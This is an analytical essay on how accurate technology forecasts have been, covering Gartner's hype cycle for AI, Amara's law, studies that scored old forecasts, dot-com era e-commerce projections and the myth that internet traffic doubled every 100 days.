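The slide towards the trough is harder to count as a successful prediction. The mood did sour, and in December 2025 MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025) said that some disillusionment had been inevitable. But two days before Gartner released its emerging-technologies chart in August 2024, The Economist had already reported that the share prices of Western firms driving the AI boom were down 10% from the previous month's peak. Gartner was largely recording a change that had already begun, as one would expect if analysts place technologies in this part of the curve mainly by their publicity.

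Adoption figures don't settle where generative AI stood either, because counting people and counting firms could put it in quite different places. Under the 2003 guide, a technology at the peak has almost no users, but millions of people were already using ChatGPT by then. In mid-2024, though, only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, according to the Census Bureau figures in The Economist, which is near the bottom of the slope in Gartner's scheme.

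Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) is similarly puzzling, because it showed generative AI heading down into the trough while "intelligent applications" that ran on generative AI were on the slope of enlightenment. Cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, had moved backwards, from the slope in 2023 to the bottom of the trough in 2024. Gartner attributed this to the many new generative AI services on the market and to customers' problems with their capacity, reliability and cost. The explanation is plausible, but it means that a technology on the slope may still fall back into the trough.

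Machine learning's path after 2016 is also hard to interpret. The Economist notes that research interest in AI was still declining as late as 2020, then rose sharply when generative AI arrived. This looks like a trough and a recovery, but the recovery came from a technology that Gartner had added to the chart under another name. A forecaster in 2016 who knew only that machine learning was at the peak could not have predicted when the recovery would happen.

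In August 2016, general purpose machine intelligence was forecast to take more than ten years to reach the plateau. Ten years have now passed, but the forecast had no upper limit, so it could be wrong only if the technology reached the plateau within those ten years. Whether it did depends on whether today's chatbots count as general purpose machine intelligence.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, went through an earlier round of hype and disappointment in the 1990s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article warning that an organisation that didn't invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later its author co-wrote an article conceding that expectations had been too high. Linden and Fenn listed both intelligent agents and AI as phoenix technologies in 2003. By December 2024 the head of Microsoft, Satya Nadella, was predicting that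 agents would take over the logic of business software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen add that the earlier disappointment proves nothing about the present, because computing has changed so much since the 1990s. They also point out that neural networks went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s.

### What a position on the curve tells a forecaster

The three curves in the table show why a peak is a poor guide to whether a technology will mature. In year 10, a technology that will mature after an eight-year delay has a height of 1.01, and one that will never mature has a height of 1.00. Four years later, with the collapse well under way, the heights are 0.48 and 0.42, and a panel of analysts probably could not tell them apart. The curves separate clearly only once the successful technology has begun to mature, and by then a forecaster can look directly at its performance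 and sales.

The curve is no better for predicting dates. According to Linden and Fenn, a technology may take from two years to two decades to cross it, and some technologies never finish, while others start over. Knowing that a technology is at the peak is therefore not enough to predict whether or when it will recover. It is also little help in judging capability, because analysts at that stage are mainly judging publicity. Even if Gartner was exactly right in 2024 that people were about to become disappointed with generative AI, no one could have inferred from this what AI systems would be able to do in 2030.

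The tests of the model are more useful to a forecaster than the model itself. For a technology known only to have fallen into the trough, The Economist's figures suggest starting with about a 40% chance of recovery, perhaps slightly more to allow for late recoveries. Evidence about the particular technology should then change that estimate substantially. Linden and Fenn similarly call the hype cycle a useful educational tool, but advise companies choosing between technologies to set priorities using methods that rate the options against each other.

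## What large collections of scored forecasts show

Since the 1970s, several researchers have collected old forecasts, in one case more than a thousand, and checked them against what happened. In most of these collections, fewer than half of the forecasts came true on time. But the studies that measured timing found that forecasters were about as likely to expect events too late as too early. This is weaker evidence against Amara's law than it seems, because an event that hasn't happened has no timing error, so the averages left out many of the worst forecasts.

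### How often forecasts come true

In *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had materialised, through "Not Yet" to "What?", for one that baffled the judges. About 45 of the 100 received an average rating of at least "Okay", the second-best grade, and were counted as accurate. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

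Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to call each innovation very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers milder readings of this remark but finds them less plausible, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at odds of up to five to one in favour (83%). The main 100 must then have had higher chances. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

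Their horizon was 33 years, which is the long run for both Gates and Ridley, so under Amara's law they should have expected too little. Instead, more than half of what they expected had not arrived by the deadline. But Albright's ratings could hardly have shown that they expected too little, because, like Kott and Perconti's scores, the ratings did not record how early an innovation had arrived.

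Computing and communications were the exception, with about 80% of forecasts right, compared with less than about half in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that the underlying technologies improved steadily for decades while their costs fell, which let more people experiment with them. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but couldn't explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti scored military forecasts for 2020 and found that accuracy was high overall but differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and other technologies. A hit rate therefore depends a lot on which technologies the forecasts covered.

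Accuracy also depends on what forecasters predict about a technology. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a subject did no better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a problem for testing Amara's law on lists like Kahn and Wiener's, because the law is about effects and most of the entries describe what technology would be able to do.

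A forecaster's score also depends on who does the scoring. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%, a figure other writers often repeat. Dan Luu, a software engineer who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, checked a list that one of those writers had cited and arrived at 7%. A high score can also be uninformative. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly because Caplan made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's rash ones.

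*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study in PLOS ONE, examines the technologies that MIT's Technology Review picked. Scoring a magazine's picks can show whether its editors recognised the technologies that became important, but not whether they were early or late, unless each pick has a date.

### Whether forecasts are too early or too late

Most of the evidence on timing comes from one research programme. The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, checked old forecasts to give the US Department of Defense a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts verified 310 forecasts in a first project. For an extension in 2012, they reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and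 verified 1,055 of them.

In findings from the programme published in 2013, Fye and colleagues reported that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Of the nine forecast attributes they examined, only the method and the horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered short rather than long horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

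Mullins then applied the same approach to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including reports by NASA, the United Nations and the think tank RAND, and verified 435 of them. Only 128 were about technology. The rest covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the horizon, and 152 of the 435, or 35%, did. The rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

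The table shows the five methods with more than ten forecasts each. "Expert sourcing" means asking specialists for their opinions, and "gaming and scenarios" means working through imagined futures.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Success rate | Events that happened | Mean signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | +0.61 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 25 | −0.42 years |
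| Models | 107 | 38% | 63 | −1.37 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 64 | −0.79 years |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 17% | 19 | −6.26 years |

A positive error means the forecast date was earlier than the event. The average error across all the events that happened, including those from two smaller methods, is about −1 year, so on the whole these forecasts were slightly too late. Individual forecasts missed by about six years on average, in either direction. The errors vary too much to distinguish the quantitative figure of +0.61 years from zero. The experts' events arrived more than six years sooner than they had expected, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they quote Amara's law to an expert.

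Mullins also plotted the signed errors against the horizon and found no trend. This counts against the simple form of the law, which implies that the errors should fall as the horizon lengthens. The study doesn't cover horizons below ten years, so it can't test what Licklider or Gates meant by the short run. But Ridley's crossover point of about 15 years is well inside the range Mullins covered, and the errors show no sign of a switch there.

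### Forecasts whose events never happened

Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis have a measured timing error. The other 187 have no recorded date for their event, so they are missing from the last column of the table. For many of these, the event has not happened yet and the error can only grow.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that someone makes ten forecasts. Five of the events happen, some early and some late, and their errors average zero. The other five are all still outstanding ten years after their dates. An analyst who averages the available errors gets zero and concludes that the forecaster is unbiased. But each outstanding forecast is already at least ten years too early, so the true average is at least

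(5 × 0 + 5 × 10) / 10 = 5 years.

This minimum rises by half a year for every year in which none of the five events happens. If one of them never happens, the average has no upper limit.

*A Forecast of Space Technology*, one of the documents Mullins scored, shows the same problem with real forecasts. This NASA report, written in the mid-1970s, looked ahead to 2000 and supplied all of the study's qualitative trend forecasts. Of its 36 analysed forecasts, 25 came true, with an average error of −0.4 years. The other 11 had no realisation date. A forecast for 2000 that had still not come true in 2018, when Mullins finished the study, was at least 18 years too early. If all 11 were 18 years too early, the average error for the whole report would be about +5 years.

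Several of the 11 were clearly overdue. NASA expected fully recycling life-support systems for large crews in 2000, and nobody had built one by 2018. It also expected that between 1975 and 2000 there would be reusable heavy rockets that land vertically and reach orbit cheaply. By 2018 a reusable heavy rocket that could land vertically existed, but it had not demonstrated the low cost. That forecast was already more than 30 years too early, measured from the midpoint of NASA's range.

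The experts' figure of −6.26 years is even less secure, because it comes from only 19 of their 58 forecasts. If seven of the other 39 were 18 years overdue, the average would rise above zero. The median among the 19 was six years too late, but if 30 of the other 39 were overdue by any amount, the median expert forecast would be too early. Nearly all of these forecasts also came from a single RAND report of 1964, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* found the opposite bias in large 1990s surveys of German and Austrian specialists. The participants who rated themselves as top experts tended to be too optimistic, partly because they underestimated how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to use it.

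Across the whole study, 13 forecasts 18 years overdue would cancel the average of −1 year. There are 187 candidates, but not all of them are delays. If a forecast that something would stay the same proved false, Mullins did not look for another date, so it has no timing error either. Other forecasts failed because technology took a different direction. NASA expected the largest spacecraft antennas for one radio frequency to be 180 metres across in 2000. They were about 9 metres across, and that frequency band is attractive partly because it works with small antennas.

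One unmet NASA forecast underestimated how much data space missions would need to transmit, predicting at least 30% less in 2000 than in 1974. Researchers expected about 5 gigabytes from the entire Skylab mission of the 1970s, but a satellite launched in 1999 was sending back 194 gigabytes a day. Treating every unmet forecast as too early would count this failure to foresee growth as excessive optimism. A correction would therefore have to check the 187 one by one. It would very probably make the forecasts look earlier on average, but by an unknown amount.

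Forecasters can also keep a forecast open by changing its date. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years, although only 15 years had passed since the first forecast. Anyone averaging the errors of completed forecasts in 2016 would have left out both of Kurzweil's.

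### The twelve forecasts that Mullins removed

Mullins also removed twelve forecasts with timing errors of more than 23 years before the analysis. Nine of them were too late and three were too early. Restoring all twelve moves the average error from about −1 year to about −1.8 years, which fits the law's first half even less well.

But five of the nine late forecasts predicted events that had already happened. One was a 1964 prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The researchers matched it with the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded an error of 42 years. They suspected that they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant, and they probably had. Without these five, restoring the other outliers hardly changes the average.

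Five of the twelve were about technology, and they differ from the rest. Three gave dates that were too late, but the events had already happened when the forecasts were made, so they can't be real examples of pessimism. The other two were too early by 25 years or more. For example, a 1964 communications forecast put an event in 1984 that happened in 2009, a delay ratio of 2.25. Two cases prove very little, but the removed technology forecasts don't support the idea that forecasters were too cautious.

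The outliers also illustrate a problem with testing the law by horizon. A ten-year forecast can be too early by any number of years, but it can be at most ten years too late, because the event can't happen before the forecast is made. A thirty-year forecast can be up to thirty years too late. Even unbiased forecasters could therefore produce something like Amara's pattern, with large errors mostly on the early side at short horizons and on both sides at long ones. Dropping the unresolved forecasts has the opposite effect, because it removes many of the largest early errors.

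### Whether the forecasts were better than guesses

Mullins concluded that all seven forecasting methods were more accurate than guessing. The calculation assumed that an event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year period, which gives a random guess a 21% chance of success. For each method, the null hypothesis (the assumption that a statistical test is meant to disprove) was that the method was at least as good as a guess. None of the tests disproved it, and Mullins took this as proof that every method was better.

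That doesn't follow, since a test may fail to show that a method is worse than guessing if there are too few forecasts. Expert sourcing succeeded 17% of the time, and a method that drew on existing sources succeeded once in eight attempts. Both methods passed, although both rates are below 21%. The correct test would assume that a method is no better than guessing and try to disprove that.

Most of the methods would still do better than guessing. Gaming and scenarios, for example, had 40 successes in 128 forecasts. Guessing would produce about 27, and the probability of getting 40 or more by luck is below 1%. The two kinds of trend analysis and the models did better still. So if one accepts that guessing succeeds 21% of the time, the conclusion is right for those methods and unsupported for expert opinion. But Muehlhauser does not find the model of guessing convincing, and it is hard to see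 why an increase in population and a new kind of rocket should both be equally likely in every year.

The 30% rule also makes longer-range forecasts easier to fulfil by chance, because the period in which a forecast can succeed grows with its horizon. A ten-year forecast can succeed in any of seven calendar years, and a thirty-year forecast in any of nineteen. Under Mullins's assumptions, a guess has a 12% chance of success at ten years and a 32% chance at thirty. The actual success rates were 34% at ten years and 37% at more than twenty. Mullins reported that no time frame was more accurate than another, but the shorter forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses would have, and the longest probably only slightly more often. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the finding by Fye and colleagues that accuracy falls with the horizon.

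### Why Muehlhauser learned little from these studies

Muehlhauser chose the source documents for the 2018 study on behalf of Open Philanthropy, but later advised against drawing any major conclusions from it. The most damaging objection is to how the researchers interpreted the forecasts. NASA predicted in 1975 that its deep-space stations would have a particular set of antennas in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the researchers scored the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Another forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was quite close, at 58.5%, but the researchers scored the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early.

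Both forecasts count as too late, although neither forecaster was pessimistic in the ordinary sense. Open Philanthropy also points out that many forecasts not about the timing of an event, such as one about Africa's average population growth over 35 years, received an error of exactly zero. The scoring created some late errors and some zeros, while the missing dates removed early errors. Both effects helped to hide any tendency to forecast events too early. There may have been no such tendency, and some events surely did arrive sooner than forecast, but we can't conclude from the study that the errors were balanced.

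Muehlhauser's other objections apply to nearly every collection of this kind. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figure for that year. Few studies include a simple comparison, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people, so nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were. Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, since the organisers of even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the forecasts afterwards. When one method does better than another, the difference may come from the subjects people applied them to.

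Some of these problems disappear if forecasters give probabilities for fixed dates. A forecast of a 30% chance of an event by 2010 can be scored in 2010 whether or not the event has happened, so no forecasts are left out as unresolved. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of this kind about world politics. In results that Open Philanthropy quotes, experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average at one to two years and 16 points at mostly three to five years, so accuracy fell only slightly. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 at horizons of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise hadn't helped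 at shorter horizons. The method would suit technology well, but a study of politics can't show whether technology forecasts are too early.

### No comparison between booms and other periods

None of these studies appears to compare forecasts made during booms with forecasts made at other times, so even an average error of zero across all the forecasts would not show whether excitement makes them worse. If boom-time forecasts were five years too early and an equal number from quieter years were five years too late, the errors would cancel out.

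The documents in the 2018 study are also unlike most of what people publish during a boom. Muehlhauser looked for authors who had worked hard on their forecasts, seemed to know how difficult long-range forecasting is, and were writing for serious readers such as government agencies. This suited a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust careful forecasts, but it left out most of the forecasts that Amara's law is meant to correct, such as those by company founders, investors and excited journalists.

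A fair comparison would also have to match forecasts by method. Two of the NASA reports in the study are about space technology and date from the mid-1970s, but their forecasts had success rates of 68% and 41%. The difference can't be due to a boom, because both reports come from the same agency and period. The more successful report extrapolated from numerical data, while the other used a more qualitative method. If boom-time forecasts usually rely on opinion and quiet-time forecasts on data, a comparison that ignored method would blame the boom for the weakness of the method. Mullins published the year, subject and method of each forecast, so someone could sort them by how much money was going into each technology at the time. But with only 128 verified technology forecasts, matching would leave few in each group.

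## Internet forecasts before, during and after the dot-com boom

The large collections of scored forecasts don't separate boom years from other years, but internet forecasts allow a small comparison between them. The dot-com boom was a surge of investment in internet companies that ended when their share prices collapsed in 2000 and 2001. Research firms published numerical forecasts of online trade as the boom was starting, at its peak and after the crash. The US Census Bureau has estimated retailers' online sales for every year since 1998, so anyone can check how far off the forecasts were at each stage.

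### Online shopping

In 1995 the research firm Jupiter Communications projected that consumers would spend $3.1 billion a year online by 1998, and its competitor Forrester projected $2.3 billion. Elon University's database of old internet predictions takes both figures from a 1999 magazine article by Evan Schwartz, who wrote that actual spending was more than $13 billion, over four times Jupiter's forecast and over five times Forrester's.

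Schwartz gave no source for this figure, which is the highest of three for that year. William Daley, the US Commerce Secretary, said shoppers had spent more than $9 billion online, apparently in 1998, according to Internet News' *Commerce Department to Measure Online Sales' Impact*. The US Census Bureau later estimated that retailers had sold $5.0 billion online, or 0.2% of all retail sales. Its definition of retail excludes travel, which probably explains part of the gap. Jupiter's forecast was 38% below the Census figure, and Forrester's was 54% below it. Both forecasts were below all three figures, but perhaps by much less than Schwartz suggested.

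Amara's law says that people expect too much of a technology in the short run, but these forecasters expected too little over just three years. Their forecasts may have been unusual even for 1995, because Schwartz was collecting the five worst predictions of the internet age. It is also debatable whether they made them before the boom or during it, since many people were already excited about the internet in 1995.

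Forrester was much bolder by 1999. Its press release that year, *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, put American online retail at $20.2 billion in 1999 and forecast more than $184 billion in 2004, which required growth of 56% a year. Forrester expected the number of households shopping online to rise from 17 million to 49 million and then level off. It also expected the average household's annual spending online to rise from $1,167 to $3,738 as people began to buy groceries and other routine goods there.

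The actual total for 2004 was $70.3 billion, or 38% of the forecast, according to *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026), a table of Census figures in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Sales first exceeded $184 billion in 2011, when they reached $196.4 billion, up from $167.0 billion in 2010. Growth that Forrester expected to take five years had taken twelve, which gives a signed timing error of +7 years and a delay ratio of 2.4. Online shopping grew quickly, by an average of 27% a year between 2000 and 2004, but meeting the forecast required twice that rate. In 2025, the latest full year, the total was $1,247.6 billion, nearly seven times what Forrester had expected for 2004.

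The delay ratio depends partly on what counts as online retail. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2000) warned that estimates from Forrester, Jupiter and others varied because the firms collected their data in very different ways. The bureau's own series excludes online travel services, ticket agencies and financial brokers, according to its *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). Forrester did not say in its press release whether it had counted travel.

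Forecasts from 2003 by Jupiter and another research firm, eMarketer, imply that travel added between 55% and 66% to other online sales. If travel is added to the Census totals in the same proportion, they pass $184 billion in 2007, and the delay ratio falls to 1.6.

Forrester may also have started from too high a base. The Census Bureau counted $5.2 billion of online retail sales in the last quarter of 1999, which suggests roughly $15–16 billion for the whole year, rather than Forrester's $20.2 billion. Scaling the forecast down in proportion gives a target of $137–146 billion. Online retail sales passed that between 2008 and 2010, for a delay ratio of 1.8 to 2.2. The forecast was much too early under all these assumptions.

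After the crash, forecasters were far more accurate. *B2C Goes From Rags to Riches* (Naraine, 2003) reported forecasts for 2005 of $133 billion from eMarketer and $132.2 billion from Jupiter Research. Both included travel, which the Census total of $88.8 billion excludes. If travel added the same proportion in 2005 as in the two firms' figures for 2003, the comparable total was about $137–147 billion, and the forecasts were 3–10% too low. Even if online travel had not grown at all after 2003, they would have been only about 10% too high.

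Jupiter also forecast $105 billion of online retail for 2007. The Census total for that year was $132.6 billion, so the forecast was 21% too low. But Jupiter described its figure as 5% of all retail spending, which implies a total of about $2.1 trillion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* puts retail sales at almost $3.5 trillion in 2004. Jupiter must have left out something large, perhaps cars and car parts, which were 16% of online retail that year. With the same share removed, the 2007 total would have been about $111 billion, close to Jupiter's forecast.

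| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast for | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Forrester | 1998 | $2.3bn | $5.0bn | 0.5 |
| 1995 | Jupiter | 1998 | $3.1bn | $5.0bn | 0.6 |
| 1999 | Forrester | 2004 | $184bn | $70bn | 2.6 |
| 2003 | eMarketer | 2005 | $133bn | about $137–147bn | 0.9–1.0 |
| 2003 | Jupiter | 2005 | $132bn | about $137–147bn | 0.9–1.0 |
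| 2003 | Jupiter | 2007 | $105bn | about $111–133bn | 0.8–0.9 |

The peak forecast was much higher, relative to the outcome, than the forecasts before and after it, as the boom claim predicts. The 1999 forecast also had the longest horizon, which gives errors more time to build up. But that can't explain the difference, because the 1999 forecast overshot the outcome by about 21% a year, whereas Jupiter's forecast for 2007 undershot by at most 6% a year.

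The forecasts of 2003 may have been better because the mood was calmer, because forecasters had several years of sales figures by then and almost none in 1995, or both. The comparison also covers only six forecasts from three firms, so one unusual forecast could produce much of the pattern.

### Trade between businesses

Research firms expected online trade between companies to far exceed online shopping by households. In February 2000 Gartner forecast that worldwide business-to-business trade online would grow about fiftyfold in five years, from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, according to Datamation's *GartnerGroup projects worldwide B2B e-commerce market to soar to $7.29 trillion* (2000). Gartner, which was already selling hype cycle charts, expected new online marketplaces, where many buyers and sellers in an industry could meet, to handle 37% of the trade.

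Forecasts for the United States had been rising for several years. In mid-1997 Forrester expected online trade between American businesses to reach $327 billion by 2002. Eighteen months later it expected $1.3 trillion by 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester*. The extra year explains only part of the increase. Assuming a steady rate of growth from Forrester's estimate of $43 billion for 1998, the newer forecast implies about $660 billion in 2002, twice the earlier figure. Forrester said trade had grown faster than it had projected. If that is true, the firm raised its forecast because of new data and not just because of the optimism of the time.

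Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* extended the forecast by a year. At the same rate of growth, the $1.3 trillion forecast for 2003 would have reached about $2.6 trillion in 2004, so the extra year accounts for almost all of the apparent doubling.

When the downturn came, Gartner cut its worldwide forecast for 2004 to $6 trillion and expected $8.5 trillion for 2005, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On those figures, the total would reach the original forecast of $7.29 trillion only about six months late. A Gartner analyst called the downturn a "reprieve" for companies that had fallen behind.

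There is no official count of worldwide trade to compare with Gartner's forecast, but the U.S. Census Bureau's American figures provide a rough test of Forrester's. Manufacturers and wholesalers made $1.82 trillion of electronic sales in 2004, about two-thirds of the $2.7 trillion that Forrester had forecast. Even this comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the Census Bureau counts orders sent by electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders in a standard format, often over private networks. Many companies were using EDI before the web existed. Forrester counted only trade in which the buyer placed the final order over the internet.

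The two definitions give very different totals. In 1998 American wholesalers alone made $109 billion of electronic sales by the U.S. Census Bureau's count, while Forrester put online trade among all American businesses at $43 billion. In 2004 EDI still accounted for 85% of wholesalers' electronic sales, excluding those of manufacturers' own sales branches. If EDI's share was the same everywhere, only about $270 billion of the $1.82 trillion was not EDI. Some EDI also travelled over the internet, so the total by Forrester's definition was between $270 billion and $1.82 trillion, and the forecast was too high by a factor of between 1.5 and 10.

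The Census figures also leave out some kinds of business, including utilities and the independent online marketplaces that Forrester expected to handle 53% of the trade. But in 2002 such marketplaces, together with all wholesale agents and brokers, accounted for only a tenth of wholesale sales. Adding all of those sales, including offline ones, would bring the 2004 total to less than $2.4 trillion.

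Forecasts with similar totals can also use different definitions. Forrester's *North America Will Lead Global eCommerce To $6.8 Trillion In 2004* gives a figure close to Gartner's original forecast. Forrester's $6.8 trillion was 8.6% of the world's sales, which implies a total of about $79 trillion, while Gartner's figure was 7% of $105 trillion. Gartner counted goods again every time someone resold them, which makes its totals much larger than those based on the value each firm adds.

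The research firms were right that trade between businesses would make up most electronic commerce. It accounted for 93% of the American electronic sales that the Census Bureau counted in 2004. *How Business-to-Business Sales Dominate e‑Commerce*, Uhrbach's study for Statistics Canada, gives a figure of 75% for Canadian online sales that year. The firms mainly misjudged how quickly companies would replace ordering systems that already worked.

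### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

Some people made wrong forecasts during the boom because they misjudged current conditions. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce stated in a paper that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It attributed the estimate to UUNET, a large operator of internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect networks.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who was measuring internet traffic at AT&T, later traced the claim for the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers. The Commerce Department had taken it from another company's paper, which credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. But in a May 2000 talk, O'Dell said the capacity of UUNET's network was doubling every four months. Nearly all of UUNET's claims from 1998 to 2000 seem to have been about capacity rather than traffic. An operator can double its capacity whether or not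 anyone uses it, so these claims were not evidence of how fast traffic was growing.

Small differences in doubling time become huge over five years:

| Traffic doubles every | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6 times | about 312,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 33,000 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times |

Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated that American backbones carried 2,500–4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 80,000–140,000 in December 2002. That is a 32- to 35-fold increase, about what yearly doubling would produce. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have reached at least 780 million terabytes in December 2002.

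These estimates are uncertain because good public statistics ended in 1994, when the National Science Foundation stopped funding the backbone. The network research group CAIDA noted that providers would not release their traffic data, "if they even had it". Odlyzko used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year, which multiplies traffic by 14 to 98 over five years, far less than 312,000.

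Measurements on individual networks also supported the slower rate. The best example in Odlyzko's *Internet growth* is the Swiss academic network, whose traffic from the United States grew by 88% a year for almost five years. When the network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States in late 1998, traffic grew faster only briefly. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so, but Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* points out that doubling took roughly twice as long according to the exchange's own data.

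The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996. Backbone traffic grew from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 110 days. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, and *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) already put it at about 100% a year. Yet in 2000 Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

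Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, then by the end of 2000 each of the world's internet users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, even assuming 500 million users, a number Odlyzko considered generous. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

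### Too much fibre

The false rate made the world seem to be running out of fibre-optic cable. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and presented this as proof that the American supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko thought such claims had surely helped to inflate the prices of optical-networking shares, and perhaps of technology shares in general.

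Odlyzko identified a second mistake, which was to apply the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of that network's bandwidth. Private lines and similar data services used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. If the internet doubled every year and the rest kept to those rates, a total of 100 units would become

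10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 160 + 173 + 66 = 399

after four years. Odlyzko's estimate of how much demand really grew by the end of 2001 is the same, about four times.

Meanwhile, companies had laid so much cable that the miles of fibre rose fivefold. New equipment also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data by sending many wavelengths of light through it. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown nearly 2,500-fold, and even this construction would have been too little. Actual demand grew far more slowly, so capacity grew 125 times as much as anyone needed.

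Global Crossing, which laid a cable across the Atlantic, failed despite forecasting traffic growth accurately. Its business plan assumed that traffic would double every year, Odlyzko told the NANOG mailing list in reply to a November 2023 post. The plan also assumed, wrongly, that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Many competitors expected much faster growth and built cables too. Odlyzko, who learned of the plan while advising on lawsuits after the crash, blames its failure on this competition and on the company's expansion on land.

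Odlyzko's impression, based on conversations with people in the industry, is that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fibre came on the market. In some cases companies pulled the newer fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom. Odlyzko asked for firmer data. The internet did eventually fill a great deal of fibre, but if Odlyzko is right, the boom paid for less of it than people often say, and the conduits may have been the boom's most useful legacy.

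### What people expected in the long run

None of these forecasts gives a figure for 2015 or later, so we can't tell from them whether people in the 1990s expected too little of the internet in the long run. It is natural to infer that they did from how large the internet has become, since online retail in 2025 was almost 18 times what it had been in 2004, but that inference depends heavily on what we imagine the forecasters would have predicted for later years.

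Forrester's 1999 forecast, for example, rises by about $33 billion a year on average. If Forrester had added the same amount every year after 2004, its forecast would have stayed too high until 2020. It would have reached $708 billion that year, the first of the pandemic, when the actual total was $785 billion. Amara's law would then hold, with the switch from too high to too low coming 21 years after the forecast. If Forrester had instead expected growth to drop immediately from 56% to a cautious-sounding 10% a year, its forecast would have been too high in every year up to 2025. Forrester did expect another surge later in the 2000s, when younger consumers reached their best-earning years, but gave no figure for it.

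At least one popular long-run prediction has been much too high so far. Uhrbach writes that many people in the late 1990s expected most retail purchases to move online eventually. In Canada the online share was 0.8% in 2004. In the United States it had reached 7.2% by 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *New Insights on Retail E-Commerce*, and it was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). The prediction had no date, so it may still come true, but anyone who expected it within 25 years was far too optimistic.

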